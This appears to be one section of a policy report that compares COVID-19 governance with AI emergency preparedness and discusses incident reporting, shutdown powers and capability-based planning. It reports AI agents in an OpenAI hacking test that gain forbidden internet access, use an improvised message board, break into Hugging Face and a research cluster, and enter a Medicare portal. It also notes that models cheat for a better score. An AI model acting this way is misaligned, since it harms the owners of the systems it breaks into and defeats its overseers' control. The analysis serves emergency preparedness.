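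Timing could also explain this result. Deaths fell in every Belgian region between the two years and rose in every Polish, Romanian and Greek one. Belgium is highly decentralized, but it also had many deaths in spring 2020, which made improvement easier. Poland and Romania had few deaths that spring, so they had more room to get worse. Because the study measures the change between the years, high early deaths make a country's result look better.

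The 2021 comparison also provides less evidence than 141 independent regions would, because its regions belong to only ten countries and every region in a country has the same authority score. Germany, the largest federation in the EU, is missing because it hadn't published the necessary data. When the researchers used each region's land area and development to allow for other influences on regional authority, the link remained significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

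### Italy and Spain

Comparing two similar countries avoids some of these problems. Italy and Spain both have tax-funded, regionally run health services, and the virus hit both in the same weeks. On 14 March 2020 Spain declared a state of alarm and put its health minister in charge of the regional health services, an arrangement called the "single command". Italy's regions kept their health powers and could add to the national restrictions. Angelici, Berta and colleagues use this difference to argue in *Divided We Survive?* that regional autonomy saved lives.

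The researchers tracked Italy for 75 days from 25 February and Spain for 75 days from 7 March, because the two countries had the same number of hospitalized patients on those dates. Relative to population, Spain recorded more cases, hospital patients, intensive-care patients and deaths. Italy still had better outcomes after the researchers adjusted for the month and the strictness of national rules. They argue that Spain's single command discouraged regions from sharing information and trying different approaches.

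Their best example of a successful experiment is Veneto in northern Italy. It tested widely, traced contacts and kept most patients at home, while neighboring Lombardy relied on its hospitals. Veneto had fewer than 20,000 cases in the first wave and Lombardy about 80,000, although Lombardy has roughly twice as many people. Madrid and Catalonia, under Spain's single command, had results much closer to each other.

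But Lombardy had the same autonomy as Veneto and a higher death rate than either Spanish region. As in the earlier example of ten regions, separate decisions produced both good and bad results. Angelici and colleagues do not settle whether Italy's other regions later copied Veneto.

A comparison of two countries also can't separate the effect of governance from everything else that differs between them. Daily figures over 75 days provide 150 observations, but they still cover only two countries. Angelici and colleagues acknowledge that Madrid stayed open while the virus spread to other regions, whereas Italy sealed off its first affected towns from 23 February. That may well have helped Italy, but the central government closed those towns, as it later closed Lombardy and then the whole country. Some of what Angelici and colleagues attribute to regional autonomy may therefore result from early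 central decisions.

The comparison between Italy and Spain also depends on how deaths are measured. Angelici and colleagues' own chart shows higher excess mortality in Italy than in Spain from January to April 2020. For March to mid-June, Corrao and colleagues found total deaths 41 percent above normal in Spain and 28 percent above normal in Italy. Kontis and colleagues studied a full year and found about 200 excess deaths per 100,000 people in Italy and about 160 in Spain. Italy's older population may account for part of that gap.

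The autumn of 2020 offers another rough test, because the countries swapped approaches. According to Angelici and colleagues, Spain returned powers to its regions while Italy centralized. From mid-September to mid-February, Italy's deaths were 20 to 40 percent above normal, and Spain's increase was smaller than in its first wave. This again favors decentralization, but Spain's severe first wave had left more people with some immunity.

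Spain's weekly health losses fell as its regions regained control. González López-Valcárcel and Lopez-Casasnovas estimated these losses in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by a person's health. The weekly loss per 10,000 such years fell from 0.64 during the first lockdown to 0.56 in the following phase and 0.51 after May 2021, when the regions had more freedom. Most Spaniards were getting vaccinated in that last phase, so the decline is weak evidence about whether the national government or the regions should have been in charge.

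### Trust and state capacity

Other researchers have asked whether trust in government and in other people mattered more than the division of powers. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. Official preparedness scores did not predict infection rates. Higher trust in government, higher trust in other people and less corruption were each associated with fewer infections.

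The researchers calculated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world might have had about 13 percent fewer infections. The figure for trust in other people was about 40 percent. Both estimates depend on the assumption that trust itself caused the difference. It plausibly caused some of it, since people who trust officials are more likely to stay home when asked. But trusting societies also tend to have less poverty and better public services, which makes the causes hard to separate.

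*Thinking politically about intersectoral action* reached a similar conclusion from case studies. Its contributors considered citizens' trust vital, along with leadership from the head of government, respect for scientific advice and a civil society free to criticize. Case studies can show how trust affected particular decisions, but the researchers chose countries partly by their death rates and wrote most of the studies when they already knew the results. That knowledge could have led them to see good leadership in countries that had few deaths.

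The competence of national governments also seems to have mattered. Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Chiara Burlina found that countries with more effective national governments were more likely to have low excess mortality in the first half of 2020, and that the quality of regional governments mattered far less. This is some evidence for strengthening national governments, though not necessarily for having them make every decision. An effective national government can help regions by publishing comparable data or buying tests, as well as by giving orders.

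### Why cause is hard to establish

Only 20 of the 89 countries classified in the 90-country analysis were federal, which is too few for a precise answer. In a group that small, an extra 1,000 deaths per million in one country raises the group's average by 50. The United States and Brazil, both led in 2020 by presidents who played down the virus, can therefore have a large effect on the result. Their failures may have had more to do with those leaders than with federalism, although a constitution affects how much damage a bad national leader can do.

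Geography also affects the comparison, because many federations are large countries with busy airports and long land borders. New Zealand and Iceland are islands, and South Korea is nearly one, so some of the unitary states' success reflects their geography. Hawaii was the only American state with no detectable rise in mortality. But Australia, a federation, is also an island, and the United Kingdom did badly despite being surrounded by water.

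Earlier epidemics create a similar bias. Taiwan and South Korea are both unitary, and both had rewritten their laws after SARS or MERS. The 113-country regression adjusts for previous outbreaks, which were associated with fewer COVID-19 deaths. However, its yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish a country that built a new testing system from one that only had cases.

The most basic problem is that these studies measure how a country normally divides power between its national and regional governments, and this division changed during the pandemic in Switzerland, India and elsewhere. The Regional Authority Index gives Spain a high score because its regions usually run health care. Spain's many deaths in the first wave therefore count as evidence against strong regions, even though the health minister in Madrid had taken over their powers.

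Specialists can also disagree about whether the same response was centralized. Toubeau describes Italy's response as centralized, while Angelici and colleagues use it as their example of decentralized coordination. Angelici and colleagues say that Spain's regions largely managed the second state of alarm, from October 2020, but González López-Valcárcel and Lopez-Casasnovas count those months as part of a centralized phase that lasted until May 2021. A better test would record who controlled each task, week by week, and compare it with later excess mortality. Even that test could make a central takeover look like the cause of the deaths that prompted it, because governments often changed who was in charge in response to rising deaths.

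## How far a pandemic resembles an AI emergency

Researchers who worry about AI began drawing lessons from COVID-19 during the first wave. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind considered how institutions would handle a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world gradually enough for people to react. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A slow takeoff could let institutions learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that they had a serious problem. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered similar chances and that most institutions had wasted them.

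Governments had dealt with SARS but failed to apply its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning to stock protective equipment and expand testing, but most did neither. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu, so anyone who wanted to act early risked looking panicky.

Taiwan and South Korea are exceptions to her claim about experience, since both applied what they had learned from one coronavirus to another. But both had suffered badly from the earlier one, and governments that knew of SARS and MERS mostly from reports did much less. If AI follows the same pattern, the countries and companies hit by the first serious emergency will be the main ones to learn from it.

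### Shah's and Dai's replies

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), expected institutions to handle AI better than COVID-19. Most had reacted to the pandemic within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough for a danger that took years to develop. He admitted that AI might never produce a crisis obvious enough to make governments hurry.

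Shah also thought that people could prevent the worst AI failures, whereas they could only limit the damage from a new disease. Developers can study the faults of weaker systems and correct them before they build stronger ones. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, for example with safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals.

Shah also argued that the pandemic had brought many new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the underlying causes of AI misbehavior would probably stay much the same as systems improved. Another participant objected that governments had failed at problems they understood well in advance. Shah conceded this and added a note that novelty did not really explain the failure. He was right to do so, since in 2019 American officials had rehearsed a mask shortage and Chinese officials had rehearsed the arrival of a new coronavirus.

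Krakovna and Shah were partly discussing different periods. Krakovna later suggested comparing slow takeoff with the years of preparation before 2020, and AI that changes the world over months with the response during 2020. A sudden AI emergency would be faster than either. Shah's optimism about having enough time applies to the years before an emergency, when governments can write laws and developers can fix faults. He said he would be pessimistic about any plan that relied on noticing a powerful system's failure and then mobilizing quickly.

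Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, expected it to become a partisan issue and thought that a dangerous system would easily find human "allies" who would obstruct an effective response. American states provide some support for this. In the spring of 2020, Republican governors were slower than Democratic ones to order people to stay at home, so party loyalty can affect the response even early in an emergency. In an emergency lasting a few hours, however, politics would matter mostly beforehand, by determining whether anyone had the authority to act.

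A later forum post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, also predicts misinformation and politicization, but expects a middling result because crises usually end in one. A reader replied that a middling result with AI might be a catastrophe. Counting the past crises that people survived can't settle that disagreement.

Krakovna became slightly more hopeful after the Omicron variant appeared, because she thought governments had generally reacted faster to it than to the original virus. This suggests that governments get better with practice at recognizing a familiar kind of warning. But she also noted that the United Kingdom had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant for political reasons, and that some countries had closed their borders to Omicron when it was already spreading inside them.

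### Seven differences that matter

| Feature | COVID-19 in early 2020 | A sudden AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cases doubled in about three days | An attack can grow within hours or minutes |
| Who must comply | Almost every household | Perhaps a few developers and cloud providers |
| Visibility of harm | Sick people, about two weeks after infection | Sometimes only computer logs that nobody has read |
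| Who holds the information | Hospitals, laboratories and local officials | The developer, and victims for their own systems |
| Adaptation | New variants over months | New methods within the same day |
| Attribution | Not needed to slow the spread | Needed to find out whose system to stop |
| Switching off the source | Impossible once the virus had spread | Possible while the model runs on known machines |

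A council that took three days to agree let COVID-19 cases double about once. If a malicious program doubled the number of computers it controlled every hour, a one-hour conference call would allow the same proportional growth, and after three days the program would have run out of computers to take over. Lessons about how premiers bargain are therefore of little use in the first hours, and lessons about preparation become more important, such as South Korea's tested procedure for approving kits or a German law that imposed restrictions automatically at a set infection rate. The person best placed to act may be an engineer on night duty, who needs advance permission to stop a system without asking headquarters or a ministry.

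An AI emergency may involve fewer actors than a pandemic, which favors central decisions. A lockdown worked only if millions of people stayed at home, which is why trust and party loyalty mattered so much in 2020. If a handful of companies run the dangerous systems, a government may need to reach only those companies, much as South Korean officials gathered test manufacturers at a train station. One careless developer can also harm people everywhere, so the argument for a common rule to prevent spillovers is at least as strong as it was for infections. But a mistaken central order would affect every major system at once, much as the faulty American test affected laboratories across the country when they had no alternative.

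This advantage of small numbers has limits. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, which its developer has published for download. And if an attack exploits a flaw in common software, thousands of hospitals and companies have to repair their own copies, so the government is trying to get a large and varied population to follow advice, as in a pandemic.

The findings about information apply best to an AI emergency. Local officials in Wuhan had the early case reports and had political reasons to withhold them. Similarly, a developer has the records of what its model did, and publishing them may hurt its sales and legal position. Outsiders may have less evidence of their own in an AI emergency than in a pandemic. Thailand and Japan could at least test their own patients. An organization hit by an attack involving the model can study its own computers, but it can't see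 the instructions the model received or what else the model has done.

Secrecy is also easier to justify in an AI emergency than in a pandemic. Publishing the virus's genome helped laboratories everywhere without making the outbreak worse, but publishing an unrepaired software flaw helps other attackers. A developer may therefore have a good reason to keep part of an incident confidential for a while. Outsiders then have trouble telling a sensible delay from one that protects the company's reputation.

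Uniform defenses are riskier against an opponent that adapts. A criminal who knows what level of activity triggers an alarm can deliberately stay below it, whereas a virus can't respond to a published infection threshold. If every developer uses the same monitoring software, one way around it works everywhere, just as one adviser's mistake affects all ten regions in the earlier example. Separate defenses would therefore provide more protection than separate lockdowns did. Governments would also have to revise their measures much faster than China revised its zero-COVID policy after Omicron.

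The COVID-19 findings have no close equivalent to attribution, which in an AI emergency means identifying whose model is responsible. A mayor could close schools without knowing which traveler had brought in the virus, but a company under attack can't switch off a model that belongs to someone else. Once the owner knows, it can stop the attack at its source, which no health ministry could do with the virus. It can do this only while the model stays on machines it controls. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* argues that advanced AI, like COVID-19, would be impossible to eradicate once released, especially because people would find it useful. That is plausible for a model that thousands of people have copied, but much less so for an experimental one inside a single company.

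### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to a test of their hacking abilities, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running with some safeguards switched off. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

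- 13 May: Agents use compromised Hugging Face accounts to send unusual files to its servers.
- Late May: An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access.
- 4–8 July: Agents overload an internal OpenAI software service. Staff rebuild it and resume testing, and agents regain internet access on the day the work is finished.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
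- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- 19 July: A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly discloses its role.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had removed the intruder and informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own model. During that time, Hugging Face could protect its own servers but could do nothing about the source of the attack. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July, and they gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July.

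Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cite people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI recognized its responsibility only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI said their report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. In his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them.

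These accounts are compatible. OpenAI could have found the suspicious activity itself but understood it only after talking to Hugging Face, the victim. In that case, each company had part of the evidence, and direct contact between them achieved more, as far as is publicly known, than Hugging Face's earlier report to the FBI. A national center could put the evidence together sooner if both companies reported to it.

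The earlier warnings resemble those in Wuhan in that the people closest to the problem saw it before anyone with the authority to respond understood it. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. There is no evidence, however, that anyone ordered staff to keep quiet, as happened in Wuhan. Concentrating the most capable models in a few companies leaves fewer places to watch, but a warning can still get lost inside a company.

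Outsiders found some of what OpenAI had missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered the extent of the May activity only in September. He argued that catching it at the time could have prevented the July breach. OpenAI had already disclosed part of that day's activity, and other researchers who reviewed his evidence found no sign that the May attempt got into Hugging Face's network. The article also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public. As in December 2019, independent observers were useful because they did not need the responsible organization's permission to look.

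OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had similar monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it knew about the incident. Researchers had the same benefit of hindsight when they chose a WeChat keyword after they knew about the outbreak in Wuhan.

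OpenAI has since made rules about who must respond to an alarm, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Many governments did the opposite in February 2020, losing time while they waited for confirmation that the danger was real. The rule is OpenAI's own, so the company can change it and other developers need not follow it.

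Central rules also hindered the defense. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. Its staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company did not see this as an argument against safety filters. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders wider access, which would have helped more before the attack. Wallace Oates's objection to central provision applies here, because a uniform rule suited most users but not one facing an emergency.

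The breach supports parts of both Krakovna's and Shah's arguments. AI developers had known for about a decade that models sometimes cheat to earn a better score, and OpenAI still missed early signs of it, which fits Krakovna's view of how institutions handle warnings. But OpenAI restricted the model, paused some training and strengthened its controls within weeks, before any AI agent had caused a disaster. Shah hoped for this kind of learning from less dangerous failures.

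### The Australian Medicare portal

In another case, the developer noticed first but took weeks to tell the victim. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The dates come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

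OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Staff began verifying the flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

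The prime minister's office therefore heard of the intrusion about 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew, at least 29 more before it told anyone in the Australian government, and another 9 before word reached the prime minister's office. A faster national command center could have shortened only those last 9 days. For comparison, the International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours to notify the WHO once it has assessed a serious event. OpenAI's account of its new rules gives a deadline for pausing dangerous activity but none for warning the owners of affected systems.

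Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the late notice of the breach and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. That is a fair question because a government that relies entirely on developers' reports has no independent way to check them, which was the WHO's position in January 2020. The released messages also show that officials, even in a democracy with little to hide, worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

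OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, but took at least four weeks to inform Australia of the Medicare case. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already made its breach public. OpenAI may also have considered the Medicare case less urgent, since its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Investigators at Hugging Face likewise found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

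Both cases are poor tests of crisis government because the harm was limited. Officials did not have to decide whether to shut down a service that millions of people used, or persuade other countries to do the same. A developer might report much faster if people were dying, or more slowly if it faced ruinous lawsuits. In both cases the agents belonged to one company, which could stop its own models and cooperated once it understood what had happened. Neither case involved a criminal group running a copied model on servers that nobody could locate.

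## Central and dispersed handling of an AI emergency

No government or international body has the power to shut down a dangerous AI system worldwide. Governments have made more progress on receiving reports of incidents than on acting on them. As of late 2026, developers report some incidents to US states and the European Union, US federal agencies offer voluntary guidance, and the United States and China are still setting up a way to warn each other.

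### Detection and reporting

An AI developer controls the records of what its systems did, much as Wuhan's officials controlled the early case reports. The US government has so far relied on persuasion to obtain such records.

On 16 October 2026 the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of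 one.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should restrict agents' network access and assume agents will often find and exploit security gaps. According to the National Law Review, they should automatically stop affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve the logs. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, make any reports the law requires, and then voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA.

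If a criminal hijacks an agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't class the event as mainly a control incident. This makes sense for studying why agents misbehave, but a hospital whose network goes down suffers either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder complains that the document neglects organizations that agents break into. The complaint is partly unfair, since developers are supposed to notify those organizations, but the document does little to help victims detect or stop an attack themselves.

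Binding duties come from elsewhere, and their deadlines vary widely.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Enforceable since August 2026 |
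| China | Operators of computer networks | 1 to 4 hours for significant security incidents | November 2025 |

La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* summarizes California's deadlines for reporting critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not count. Even a prompt report of the Medicare intrusion would have gone to California rather than Australia. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law covering frontier models.

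*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that reporting laws assume the office receiving a report can identify the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. It says the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, has applied since 2 August 2026. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, so the rule probably has little practical effect yet. The EU's separate duties for the most capable models matter more in an emergency.

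### Warning other governments

AI has no treaty like the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report serious outbreaks. The closest equivalent is an agreement that the United States and China reached in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which announce a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The American statement uses "SI", short for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

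*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue and were still establishing the warning channel.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* cites a vaguer account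 from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working.

Political disputes could disrupt even a working channel. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but rarely used it. Military officials from both countries met on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and the American side gave no details of any specific agreements.

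The channel also gives no country besides the United States and China a right to receive warnings, and in the Medicare case Australia was the country that needed one. It could still carry many of the most important warnings, because so many frontier developers are American or Chinese. A wider treaty looks unlikely soon, since Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

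### Authority to contain

In 2020, leaders who had the legal power to close a city often hesitated to use it. Rules that settled the decision in advance, such as Germany's infection threshold for local restrictions once it became law, worked better. Many governments still lack comparable legal powers for an AI emergency, let alone rules for when to use them.

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. According to Tam's *United States*, bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations, which are still only proposals, would also require independent safety testing and let the state limit the use of AI to design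 its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

A California shutdown order could reach farther than most state laws because several leading developers have their headquarters there. It could turn off a service for users in Brazil or Norway, who have no vote in California. Australian states' border closures similarly burdened people who lived outside those states.

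The European Commission has more explicit powers over the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Officials designed these powers for products on the European market. A recall doesn't stop someone from running a stolen copy on rented servers, and a fine doesn't deter them if the Commission can't find them.

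China can probably act fastest at home. Its revised national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks, and the state can give orders to both developers and data centers. But local governments normally handle less serious emergencies, and higher levels take over as the danger grows. Local officials therefore have to report the incident and admit how serious it is, which Wuhan's officials failed to do in January 2020.

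### Limits on emergency powers

An official who can turn off an AI system in minutes could do so by mistake or for political reasons. Once hospitals and banks depend on such systems, a wrongful shutdown could be an emergency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long argued that legislators should limit emergency powers before a crisis, while they can still think calmly about abuse. U.S. presidents have kept renewing an emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, which supports this concern.

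Some limits on officials' emergency powers need not slow their response. A law could let officials suspend a system for 72 hours on specified evidence, then require a court or legislature to approve any extension. It could also make them publish their reasons afterward and compensate companies they wrongly shut down. Germany's automatic COVID-19 restrictions and the WHO's temporary recommendations also had expiry dates. Court review is a weaker safeguard if it comes late, as it did for Western Australia's border closure.

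Limits on who may act, and on what evidence, are harder to write. Requiring proof of harm would make officials act too late against an AI system that spreads within hours, but letting them act on "any serious threat" would permit almost anything. Legislators also can't foresee every danger, so they would have to leave officials some discretion. People disagree largely about whether wrongful or late shutdowns are the greater risk. The pandemic supports both concerns, since China's leaders kept using their zero-COVID powers for too long and British ministers were too slow to use theirs in 2020.

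### One central body or several

Shortly before the pandemic, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weighed the case for a single global AI institution, drawing on the history of trade and environmental treaties. A strong central body can influence even organizations it doesn't control, as when environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of breaking the World Trade Organization's rules. Separate bodies can contradict each other. The ozone treaty, for example, encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Small countries also struggle to send experts to every forum.

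However, large institutions take a long time to create. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to negotiate tariff cuts, while the 125 parties to the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues also call central bodies brittle, meaning they adapt badly to unexpected events and can fail suddenly. A single institution gives lobbyists one place to apply pressure, and its public failure could discredit better proposals. Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters most, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than several uncoordinated ones.

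The argument that centralized institutions are slow applies more to creating them than to running them. A body with staff on duty and a clear mandate can act within hours, even if it took years to negotiate. The argument that a single failure can cripple a centralized response is stronger, as the faulty American COVID-19 test showed.

Cihon and colleagues also argue that a dispersed system fails only if all its parts fail at once. This is true of detection, where one alert observer is enough, but containment can fail if a single country leaves a system running. Suppose three national authorities each have an independent 80 percent chance of success at each task. The chance that at least one detects the threat is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, while the chance that all three contain it is 0.8³, or 51.2 percent. Authorities that rely on the same monitoring software will tend to succeed or fail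 together, which makes detection less reliable than these figures suggest and containment more reliable. The calculation still supports having many observers and a common rule for containment.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a report from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that governments are unlikely to agree on such rules before a disaster, because competition between the United States and China makes binding limits nearly impossible for now. A crisis could weaken resistance to such limits, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety and the 2008 crash did for banking. The report therefore recommends that governments draft treaties now, give their AI safety institutes formal crisis powers, and decide in advance what conditions would trigger emergency decisions. It also calls for the people who make those decisions to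 be democratically accountable.

The advice about preparation is sound, but a disaster doesn't reliably produce agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments were still arguing over the pathogen-sharing annex more than six years later. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises don't reliably produce good governance and treat the pandemic as a cautionary tale. Their more modest proposals depend less on a disaster. A government can give its own safety institute a formal role without waiting for a treaty. At a minimum, the institute should be among the first to hear of incidents like the Medicare breach, which Australia's institute learned about late.

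### Pooled expertise and resources

In 2020, pooling resources worked best when organizers gave people a simple way to join, as the RECOVERY trial did with its short web form. AI emergencies will require powerful computers, people who can investigate an agent's behavior, and AI models that don't refuse to examine attack code. Frontier developers have most of these, but a hospital or small government under attack may have none.

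American agencies are building a network of contacts. CISA used exercises with companies to develop a playbook for cooperation, according to its page on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's AI cyber tabletop exercises. ExecutiveGov reports that a NIST working group of organizations interested in monitoring and containing AI agents commented on the October practices. NIST also plans to create a permanent community for AI incident management and update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines, and that participants in an earlier workshop of more than 400 people warned that agents may fail faster than humans can respond.

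These groups can write better advice and introduce people to each other, which helped South Korea when it needed test kits quickly. But they don't give victims a contact who is obliged to send help. An agreement to lend investigators could help, but like the American states' lending of ventilators, it would fail if every member needed help at once. Governments would therefore also need their own reserves, including computers and models that responders have already tested. Hugging Face, for example, had to find a suitable model during its investigation.

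### Learning afterward

Outsiders led the British and Swedish COVID-19 inquiries, but after an AI incident the developer usually writes the main account. The October practices recommend a report on each incident and call independent forensic audits advisable. No federal investigator has a mandate like the National Transportation Safety Board's for plane crashes that specifically covers serious AI incidents, whichever company is involved.

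Without common reporting, nobody knows how many incidents there have been. The security executive writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, but thought the true number was probably above 80. His security company may benefit from the alarm, so his estimate is a rough guess. Near-misses are even harder to count, because a company that reports them may look less safe than one that doesn't.

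A NIST workshop in May 2026 distinguished information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, for collective learning. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Companies may share near-misses more freely if the information can't be used to punish them, but an authority investigating real harm needs the power to demand evidence, so one office could find it hard to do both jobs.

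American states could learn from one another's laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements its law to affect AI policy elsewhere. California has also passed laws on independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, while Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. But if states define incidents differently, officials will have trouble comparing results, as they did with regional COVID-19 data.

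### Planning by capability

Governments usually prepare by ranking dangers by likelihood and harm, as the British planners did when they concentrated on influenza. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments instead identify what they must be able to do across many possible AI crises. Military planners have long used this approach, called capability-based planning.

The researchers begin with a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar scenarios, they vary three features within each class. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action.

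They then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". For each capability and scenario, raters answer five questions:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it?
- Effectiveness (E): how much would it help, from 1 to 3?
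- Externalities (X): how much harm would using it cause others, from 1 to 3?

A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2. Shutting down a data center might score E = 3 against a rogue system but X = 3 if hospitals also depend on that data center, so it would fail. The share of scenarios in which a capability passes determines its rank.

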